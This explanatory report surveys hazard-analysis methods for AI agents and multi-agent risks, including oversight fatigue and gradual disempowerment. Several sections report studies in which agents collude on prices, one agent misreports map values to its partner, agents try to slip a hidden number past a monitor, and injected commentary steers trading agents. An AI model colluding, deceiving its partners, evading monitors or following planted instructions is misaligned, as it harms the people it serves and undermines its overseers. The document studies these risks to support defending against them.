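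STECA produced about 50 findings. The public documents describe technical controls in some detail but are much vaguer about who is responsible for them. They assign nobody to four tasks, including pausing the model and reporting incidents to the regulator. Under them, a senior safety officer can approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody has the matching power to cut deployment back. The findings cover only what outsiders can check, and real companies may have filled these gaps without saying so publicly.

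Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine seven control actions and listed 22 ways they could be unsafe. They single out the case in which the safety team shuts down an agent after it has produced something harmful. Even if the decision is right and the shutdown works, a slow decision procedure or a delayed alert can mean it comes too late to prevent the harm. This seems quite plausible because, according to the public sources, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and by then automated systems may already have picked up the agent's code.

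FRAM revealed four patterns that could weaken a well-designed set of controls:

- **Controls drift together.** Over months, exceptions to permissions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows.
- **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Its code and tests gradually fill the codebase, so later checks compare its work with its own earlier judgements.
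- **Explanations steer reviewers.** They read the agent's account of its code alongside the code itself, and tend to confirm the account instead of judging independently.

The drift pattern is the most important for gradual risks. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as productivity targets and tiresome false alarms, push them all in the same direction, so controls that should back each other up weaken together. An annual check that every control still exists would miss this. Carlucci and colleagues instead recommend tracking measurements over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the delay between an alert and a response. The office could also record how long the colleague spends on each approval.

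STPA did identify some gradual changes, though. Its list of causes in this study includes overseers who trust the agent too much after a good record, or who get used to warning signs because earlier ones proved harmless. It might have found more. Carlucci and colleagues recorded no errors of duration for any of the seven control actions, even though one of them was changing the agent's permissions. A temporary permission that nobody withdraws seems to be a clear case of an action applied for too long, and it is also how exceptions accumulate in the drift pattern. FRAM mainly added the connections between controls, which are hard to see when analysts examine control actions one at a time.

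The study has considerable limits. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but the study relied only on documents about how work is supposed to happen. The method also assumes nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They have not confirmed that any of the remaining hazards occurs in practice.

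Carlucci and colleagues also disagree with Wisakanto and colleagues about method. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend event trees and fault trees, two standard diagrams for tracing accidents forwards and backwards. Carlucci and colleagues rejected both, partly because the diagrams assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. This objection seems right for the drift pattern, where any starting point would be arbitrary. It is weaker when a gradual harm passes through recognisable stages, such as when a firm stops replacing buyers who leave and later has nobody who can check a price.

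### How well do the methods work?

All three take a lot of effort. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that their more thorough assessments may require too many resources for smaller organisations or urgent decisions. STPA quickly generates more material than people can use. In the coding study, 22 unsafe actions led to about 250 loss scenarios, even though the control structure was simple. Carlucci and colleagues found these far too detailed to work with and made the list usable by grouping them into about 30 general types. However, such grouping can easily hide an unusual scenario.

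They used a language model to write the scenarios and a separate instance of it to group them, and they caution that this may have skewed the selection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes the concern further by applying STPA to an AI-assisted STPA tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The last is much like the hidden instructions on a supplier's web page.

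Different analysts also get different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that others working from the same sources would probably draw other control structures and find other hazards. The best tests of this come from workplace safety research outside AI. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) examined STPA and two other methods that analyse whole systems. It measured whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well their results matched a reference list. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods scored only weak to moderate on both measures.

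In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods, including STPA and FRAM, on a hypothetical workplace. STPA did best overall, identifying the highest share of the benchmark's risks with the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

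*Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat and Salmon, examines another method of this family and provides the most useful result for practice. Individual participants did poorly, but pooling their results improved performance significantly. Experts also reviewed the "false alarms", which were risks that participants named but the benchmark did not, and judged that some may be credible. This is a problem for all such tests, because these methods are meant to find hazards that nobody has listed, and a test against an existing list counts those as mistakes.

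The evidence is thinner for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that might leak its developer's code, and Barrett and colleagues cite it as showing that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Jackson and colleagues call the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, and the framework's workbook was still in initial user testing when it was published. None of these works shows that an organisation had fewer accidents after using the methods.

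The results therefore belong in the risk register as unproven entries until someone checks them against logs or observes the work. The pooling result also suggests that two or three people should analyse a system separately and combine their lists, which may well matter more than which method they choose. Even a combined list will miss hazards outside the boundary set for the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to a single company, and Barrett and colleagues left out harms that arise when AI agents in separate systems affect one another.

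## What can go wrong when many agents interact?

The office's purchasing agent has to deal with other agents. The office's supplier may use one to set prices, its bank may use one to check payments, and hundreds of other offices may run purchasing agents on the same model. Even if each agent passes its own hazard analysis, the group could still do damage.

Interactions between agents can go wrong in four main ways. In a **cascade**, one agent's error becomes another agent's input. For example, a warehouse agent wrongly reports a paper shortage, a pricing agent raises the price, and the purchasing agent stocks up before it rises further. **Correlated behaviour** needs no contact between agents, because agents that share a model or read the same news can make the same mistake at the same time. In **herding**, agents copy earlier choices, which makes later agents more likely to copy them too.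 Agents might buy from a supplier because it tops a bestseller list, and their purchases then help keep it there. **Conflict and collusion** come from the agents' goals. Pricing agents might mislead each other to win a sale, or keep prices high together at the office's expense.

### Why isn't it enough to test each agent?

Most safety methods assume one model responding to one person. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption no longer holds once one model's output becomes another's input, because models that each follow their rules can still fail as a group. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiments.

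In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in 15 simulated scenarios. They gave the agents fixed roles and usually varied one or two features at a time, such as who could see which message. They ran most conditions three to ten times.

A model that asks for clarification when working alone may not do so when working in a group. Alone, GPT-4o asked about ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several places share. Huang and colleagues then put GPT-4o into pipelines where a first agent turns the request into instructions and other agents carry them out. They tried two travel requests and two share-trading requests, three times each, and the first agent never asked for clarification. For the Springfield trip, it chose one of the places itself. In two of the four cases, the later agents also had enough information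 to notice the problem, but they didn't ask either.

A test of the model alone would therefore have shown a strength that disappeared in use. It is less clear that interaction caused the failure. The first agent reads the request before any other agent acts, so it may have failed because it was told to act as a planner. Testing a model alone with the planner's prompt would have distinguished between the two explanations.

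### Errors that travel down a line

In the study's most dramatic cascade, a medical case passes through five agents. The second agent recommends the correct treatment based on clinical guidelines. The third plays a senior clinician with strong biases and recommends the wrong one. The fourth audits the plan, and the fifth writes the final version. The final plan was right in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the clinician's standing, but wrong in all ten when their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

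A single cue defeated both the auditor and the final writer, two seemingly separate safeguards. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The auditor was already a weak safeguard because its instructions limited it to checking allergies, doses and similar details.

Errors can also build up without any agent recommending anything wrong. In another scenario, an "engineer" agent interprets a product report, a "designer" turns the interpretation into an advertisement, and a "product manager" polishes the result. Each sees only what the previous agent wrote. GPT-5 scored how far the advertisement differed from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The average scores for five products, with three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement omits an important limit, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only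 in pools. The 61 distortions found included 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations and two outright fabrications.

Huang and colleagues attribute the drift to the handoffs, but they did not have a single agent write an advertisement directly from the report for comparison. Advertisements tend to exaggerate, so some of the drift would probably have appeared even with one agent.

### Two hundred firms and one fault

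Correlated failures are harder to spot, because each agent's own record can look the same whether or not the agents fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 firms each rely on an agent to place orders, and each agent fails on 1% of days. The failures might be independent, or they might all come from one shared fault, such as a bad update to a model that every firm uses.

| Illustration: 200 firms | Independent failures | One shared fault |
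|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 2 | 2 |
| Days with no failure | 13% | 99% |
| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with all 200 agents down | 1 in $10^{400}$ | 1 in 100 |

Independent failures and a shared fault both average two failures a day across the 200 firms, and in both cases each firm sees one bad day in 100. No firm could tell the two cases apart from its own tests or logs. The shared fault even looks safer most of the time, because nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100. But a firm whose agent is down can turn to suppliers and competitors that are working normally when failures are independent, and it loses that option when all 200 agents stop at once.

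Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for them. If $N$ agents each deviate from the right action with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between any two agents' deviations is $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average deviation is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{(1-\bar\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

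The first term shrinks as agents are added because independent errors cancel out. The second term doesn't depend on $N$, so adding agents can't bring the total below it.

Even a weak correlation between firms' failures makes the share of firms that are down vary much more from day to day. If failures are independent, the share of the 200 firms that are down on a given day has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Going from 200 firms to 20,000 cuts it to 0.07 points if failures are independent, but only to 3.1 points if the correlation is 0.1. Having many firms in a market is therefore much less protection than it appears if their agents tend to fail together.

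### When similar traders are right, and when they are wrong

Ross and colleagues then measured how alike models are. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models.

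Pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging any number of these models would not reduce the variance below about 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 of a single model. If this holds more widely, buying from several AI companies offers less protection than one would hope.

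The evidence for the capability effect is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because each model appears in six of them. The remainder is also not necessarily error. Ross and colleagues recognise that two good traders might respond to a price trend in the same way because that response is sensible.

The main experiment simulates a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders are language-model agents, and the rest are "noise traders" that buy and sell at random. Each run uses only one model, and the experiment varies the agents' share of the market, with five runs per condition.

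The average gap between the asset's price and its true value fell steadily as agents made up a larger share of traders. With only agents trading, the gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents behaved alike, but their estimate of the asset's value was roughly accurate, so together they pushed the price towards that value. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when price and value differed.

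Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's input in every round, this time with three runs per condition. Mixed, neutral commentary did little harm. According to all eight pieces in the other condition, the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With this misleading commentary, the price error rose as the share of agents increased, and when only agents traded, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders. Every order moved the price in the right direction with neutral commentary, but with the misleading commentary only 68% did for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

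This is good evidence that the same similarity between agents can steady a market or destabilise it, depending on the information they share. The size of the effect is less informative. The commentary also instructed agents to trade on the lower value, so the test is more like an attack that plants instructions with every trader at once than an ordinary rumour. Noise traders can't be misled because they ignore all information, so human traders who read the same commentary would have been a fairer comparison.

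The market simulation also doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models compared, was wrong most often after the misleading commentary, but three models are too few to show a trend.

### Following the crowd

Ross and colleagues' traders went wrong because they all read the same commentary. Herding can also start without outside misinformation, when a few early choices happen to be visible to other agents.

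In Music Lab, a classic 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, people in separate online "worlds" chose among the same 48 unknown songs. Where they could see how often others had downloaded each song, early leaders pulled further ahead, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) repeated the design with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent was a model with an invented persona and musical taste. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent chose.

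For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds:

- one independent world with 1,440 agents and no visible counts
- eight "weak influence" worlds with 720 agents each, where counts were visible but the titles came in random order
- eight "strong influence" worlds with 720 agents each, where the most recommended songs also came first

This makes 168,480 agents in total. To measure herding, they compared each song's share of recommendations under influence, $p_i$, with its share in the independent world, $q_i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

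$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the counts don't affect recommendations, and it grows as recommendations move away from what agents would have chosen by themselves. On average, it was about nine times the figure from the original human experiment under weak influence, and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human level, but the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

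People also recovered better than the agents did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the agents, popularity showed no consistent movement, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. It might still have moved closer in a longer run.

The comparison with humans is rough. Music Lab participants listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents had to pick exactly four from a list of titles. A title reveals little about a song, so it was fairly reasonable for the agents to rely on the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, herding weakened but the main patterns remained.

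Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general intelligence score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence. This study tested whether agents follow choices they can see, while Ross and colleagues, who found that more capable models behave more alike, tested whether models arrive at similar choices separately. Both findings can hold, because a model can ignore other agents' choices and still make the same choice as other capable models. More capable models may therefore reduce herding while leaving correlated failures as likely as before, or making them more likely.

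### Collusion, conflict and shared resources

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that, unlike those in the song experiment, could gain from each other's choices. They gave no instruction to collude or deceive except in the last scenario below, where they told two agents to get a hidden number past a monitor.

| Scenario | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices | Basic prompt; advice to value long-term profit; the same advice with a patient persona | Collusion in 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs |
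| Three agents queue for cheap computing time | Moving another agent up the queue is free, or costs $80 | When free, two agents tended to help each other and the third could not finish; the fee made the alliance temporary |
| Five agents share a server | Own quality first; shared limit first; no stated order | Excess demand in all three, worst with own quality first |
| One agent passes a map's values to another | None | 72 of 128 reports were false |
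| Three agents divide up a project | Six mixes of instructions and rewards | All three runs failed when two of the three tasks paid badly |
| Two agents try to pass a number by a monitor | None | No success in 10 runs |

In the pricing scenario, each seller pays 10 for an item and the lowest price wins the sale, so competition should push prices down towards 10. The sellers set prices for ten rounds and could message each other. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed high. This happened in four of 15 runs, which shows that collusion can occur without instructions to collude. But with five runs per condition, the difference between the prompts could easily be chance.

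The server scenario shows most clearly how individually reasonable requests can add up to a bad result. The server has 20 units of computing power, and each agent can ask for between 2 and 8. If the total exceeds 20, the server cuts every request by the square of the overshoot:

$$\text{received} = \text{requested} \times \left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents ask for 4, each receives 4. If one of them asks for 8, it receives 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. Each agent therefore gains by asking for more, but if all five ask for 8, each receives only 2. The agents kept exceeding the limit even when their prompts made respecting it the main goal. This is a reason to be wary of controls that consist only of instructions.

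The false reports came from a scenario in which two drones explored a map that only one of them could see. That drone's prompt made the team's score its first priority and its own score its second. It misreported values in all eight runs, often by swapping a 1 and a 2, so that its partner, which had no way to check, chose the lower-value squares. It is debatable how much this shows about deception in practice, because the set-up rewarded misreporting and the drone could not be caught.

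The agents' failure to pass a hidden number is mildly reassuring, but they ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Stronger models might well succeed.

### Scenarios for power grids and welfare offices

Experiments like these cover a few agents in a narrow task. Darius and colleagues instead construct scenarios for whole systems. They first describe a system's levels and assume that AI agents work at each one. In an electricity network, for example, the levels run from household devices to cross-border trade. They then take a mechanism from earlier research and trace it through the system in diagrams, marking where a later step feeds back into an earlier one. Finally, they classify the feedback as stabilising, reinforcing or mixed, and state the general risk.

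In the herding scenario described by Darius and colleagues, an optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, so agents that follow trends buy too. The trade press reports the rise, and agents that read the news buy more. The price keeps rising above the real cost of generation until an outage or a wave of selling brings it down. All the feedback in this scenario is reinforcing. Adding agents that bet against the trend makes the feedback mixed, and Darius and colleagues then expect a series of bubbles that form and burst unpredictably.

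In the welfare scenario, one agency's agent marks a claimant as high-risk and agents at other agencies receive the label. They reach the same judgement because they rely on similar data and scoring rules. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation but adds little evidence. The claimant then faces more checks and delays, and public trust slowly declines.

Together with a literature review, the scenarios produced 17 risks in seven categories:

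| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | Too little communication; oversensitivity to changes in others' behaviour; uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | Early, possibly mistaken signals that spread |
| Limit (where the system settles over time) | Declining quality when agents train on each other's output; overly close coupling; herding; adaptation that reinforces a bad pattern |
| Exit | Distrust that leads agents to leave |
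| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; a small group controlling the rest; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Misuse of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; unsafe systems made of safe agents; chaotic behaviour |

Agents can also fail because they communicate too little. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents that could not communicate chased each other around a grid instead of splitting up to collect items.

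The categories overlap because some describe when a risk appears and others describe what the agents do. The electricity bubble belongs under "limit" because it is herding, but it also starts with an early signal that spreads. A company using the list for its register would do better to also record the mechanism, since a cascade and a shared fault need different controls.

A scenario can also sound plausible but contain a doubtful step. In the herding scenario, a forecast of plentiful renewable power would normally lower electricity prices because it means more supply, so the first agents would have good reason to sell. The feedback loop could still start from another signal, but the method has no way to catch such mistakes, and it doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are.

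### How much do the simulations show about the real world?

All three experiments show that a mechanism can occur, which is enough to put it in a risk register, but they are a poor guide to how often it will occur. In the medical pipeline, changing how two prompts described one agent moved the error rate from 0% to 100%. A hospital with differently worded prompts could have any error rate in between, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for hospitals.

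Fixed roles probably exaggerate some risks. The simulated agents could not call a supervisor, change supplier or leave the market, and no regulator could halt trading. Running every agent on the same model also makes them more alike than agents in a mixed population. Ross and colleagues note that identical starting portfolios add to this similarity, because agents with the same cash and stock reach their limits at about the same time. Other simplifications could hide risks. Real markets contain many connected assets, and real agents may adapt to each other over months instead of ten rounds.

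The case for correlated failure is the strongest because it rests mainly on arithmetic. If agents' errors are positively correlated, adding more agents can't remove the part of the error they share, in any industry. The size of that correlation among agents in real use is unknown. The case for tacit collusion is weaker because it rests here on four runs out of 15. The case is weaker still for infrastructure, since none of the three experiments simulates a power grid or anything like one.

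The real cases cited in this research mostly involve older software. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Darius and colleagues cite the legal case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and allegedly helped them keep rents high without an explicit agreement. They also cite SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for welfare fraud and was used only in poor neighbourhoods.

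The Flash Crash is the best evidence among these cases because it shows that similar automated traders can disrupt a real market within a day. The RealPage allegations concern landlords who share one supplier and its data, so they are more relevant to shared dependence than to separate agents learning to cooperate. SyRI shows that a flawed risk score can harm many people, but it was a single scoring system, not a group of agents confirming each other's judgements.

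Better evidence would not be hard to collect in principle. Firms that use agents could record the date and cause of each failure as well as the total number of failures, and a regulator or insurer could compare the dates across firms. Ross and colleagues call for audits of correlation across populations of models, alongside tests of individual models. In the 200-firm example, pooling a few months of dates would reveal the shared fault, which no firm could find in its own records.

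## How do small harms build up into large ones?

Pooling the dates of failures helps only when each failure can be dated. If the office's buyers gradually forget what paper should cost, nobody can say when it happened, and it won't appear in any incident report.

Small harms can grow large through repetition, accumulation or feedback. People who discuss gradual risk often confuse these three processes, although each calls for different evidence and remedies.

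### Repetition: many chances for one accident

An agent that hardly ever makes a serious mistake will probably make one if it acts often enough. If each action has a probability $p$ of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such event in $n$ actions is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harmful event, the chance of at least one such event is about 10% after 1,000 actions, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. Runs of 10,000 actions contain one event on average, but the chance is below 100% because some runs contain two or three events and 37% contain none.

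In this process every action carries the same risk, and the harm comes suddenly instead of building up. Methods designed for accidents therefore handle repetition well, as long as the analyst calculates the risk over a year of actions and not just one. The formula assumes that events are independent, so it doesn't apply when they share a cause, like the failures of the 200 firms' agents after a bad update.

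### Accumulation: damage that stays

Other harms leave something behind. Let $S(t)$ be the stock of damage after $t$ months, $h$ the harm that each month adds, and $r$ the share of the stock that heals each month. Then

$$S(t+1) = (1-r)\,S(t) + h$$

As an example with invented figures, let $S$ measure how much purchasing knowledge the office has lost. Leaving the work to the agent raises $S$ by 2 points a month, while training and occasional practice lower it. When $S$ reaches 30, nobody in the office can spot a bad order any more.

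The stock starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling of $h/r$. If 5% heals each month, the ceiling is 40 and the stock passes 30 in month 28. If 10% heals each month, the stock levels off at 20 and never reaches 30.

| Illustration: stock of damage after | 5% heals | 10% heals | 10% heals, with strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.6 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| 12 months | 18.4 | 14.4 | 26.8 |
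| 28 months | 30.5 | 19.0 | 74.1 |
| 60 months | 38.2 | 20.0 | 228.1 |

After six months, the first two columns are too close for any realistic test of the buyers to distinguish, yet only one leads to trouble. Counting incidents wouldn't help either, because the monthly harm is always 2 in both columns. The office would have to measure the stock itself or how fast it heals.

Stopping the cause also works more slowly for accumulated harm than for repeated harm. Switching off the agent immediately removes the chance of another bad payment, but accumulated damage takes time to heal. If the office switched the agent off in month 28 and 5% of the remaining damage healed each month, half would still be there more than a year later. The permission exceptions in the FRAM study of a coding agent also accumulated, since each one stays until somebody removes it.

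The equation is simple, but its weakness is that the numbers simplify reality. Real skills don't fade at a constant rate, and few thresholds are as sharp as 30.

### Feedback: damage that changes the rate of damage

Buyers who know less may hand over more work, which makes them forget faster. Suppose 10% of the damage heals each month, but each point of lost knowledge adds 0.05 points to the next month's harm. This feedback cancels half the healing, so the office follows the 5% column and passes 30 points in month 28 after all. If each point adds 0.12, as in the last column, feedback adds more damage than healing removes, so the total grows without limit and passes 30 points in month 14.

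Feedback can also slow the build-up. A few embarrassing orders might prompt the buyers to check prices again, and the stock would level off sooner. Much of the debate about gradual catastrophe is about which of these reactions would be stronger.

### What social media suggests

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a long history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Researchers can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a slow change in someone's judgement leaves no such record. Slow changes are also hard to attribute to the chatbot. Someone who grows lonelier while using one may be lonely because of it, or may be using it because they are lonely. To measure such a change, researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, whereas when they test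 single answers they can count the bad ones.

The same problem arose earlier on social media, where moderators can approve every post in a feed that, as a whole, shows its reader only one side. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another study, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, so an average could hide the second group.

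They suggest that conversational AI may strengthen the feedback loop. A feed picks from existing posts, but an assistant can answer the user's latest objection, remember it next week and carry it over from work to personal matters. This is a hypothesis, and the direct evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, using a flattering AI for three weeks affected people's advice seeking and their satisfaction with real social contact. A four-week randomised experiment found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use it assigned. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the experiment doesn't show whether heavier use was the cause.

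Li and colleagues write mainly about conversation. With agents, the most obvious feedback loop is in approvals, because a user who has seen fifty harmless requests has less reason to read the next one.

### Is human oversight wearing out?

The best figures on this come from Anthropic, which has an interest in defending its own product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company's coding agent now relies on an automated check instead of asking users to approve each action. Users had been approving 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

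A high approval rate could mean that most requests were safe, so Anthropic commissioned a test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

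The overall figure is striking even if testers care less about a practice project than developers do about their own code. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Fatigue may explain it, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been careless from the start. This kind of fatigue also presumably passes overnight, so it works on a much shorter timescale than losing a skill.

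A permission setting lasts longer than a single approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic found that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of this is probably sensible. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that experienced users rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Whether that protects them depends on how well they watch. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, are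 tired or have too much of it to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Reliance and lost skill

Reliance is growing quickly. Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. The three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that the share of participants who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the last wave, 74.0% consulted it on difficult problems. These figures don't show that anyone's skills declined, and people can rely on a tool without much harm, as they do with calculators.

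The most discussed evidence of actual skill loss comes from medicine, and it concerns an AI aid rather than an agent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they performed without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that the study included only 19 doctors, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill should have lowered that number too. The study justifies further research but is too weak to supply a value for $h$.

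Experiments give firmer results, but over much shorter periods. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. But the amount of independent reasoning people kept doing predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also concludes that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI. If so, an office could raise $r$ without giving up its agent, for instance by having buyers estimate a price before they see the agent's estimate.

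Employers may not check whether workers are losing skills, because performance with AI often improves. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better across data science tasks than those without. An employer who looks only at finished work would see a gain whether or not workers' own skills had declined. Among developers, 12 of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) worried about losing their own understanding of their code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) still lists the long-term effect on review skills as a question for future studies.

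### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Some researchers think the same processes could cause a civilisation to collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the **decisive** route, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically because a superintelligent AI pursues the wrong goal. On the **accumulative** route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

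The decisive route is driven by one superintelligent system that could reach nearly everything at once. In the accumulative route, many ordinary systems disrupt particular sectors, and the disruptions then reinforce each other. Kasirzadeh compares this second route to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

In an imagined scenario set in 2040, years of manipulation, hacking, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have left institutions fragile and people distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. In the stock model, fragility is the stock, and the cyberattack is a sudden event that a healthier society would have survived. An analyst who lists only events would miss the fragility that allowed the cyberattack to lead to war.

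One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. But most of those economies recovered, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread fast than that the harm is permanent. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complex set of causes. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity and says it calls for monitoring and simulation. This seems right as a research agenda, though it leaves open where the critical thresholds are.

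### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe without a trigger. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

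If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades. Firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue and so have less need to attend to their citizens. The same might be true of a state that relied on taxes from AI companies. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

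Feedback between the systems makes the problem harder to fix. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people become dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

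Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step. It argues that people may stop earning wages but will still own capital, which AI can invest for them, and that governments can tax anything AI systems earn. Wealth and power would then concentrate among the people who own the capital. Davidson considers this a serious risk, but a different one from all of humanity losing control. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect their own position, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is technically aligned (does what people intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

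Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments has nothing to fall back on. Formal power can also outlast real power, as it has for the British monarch, in whose name the government still collects taxes. That example only partly supports the argument, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

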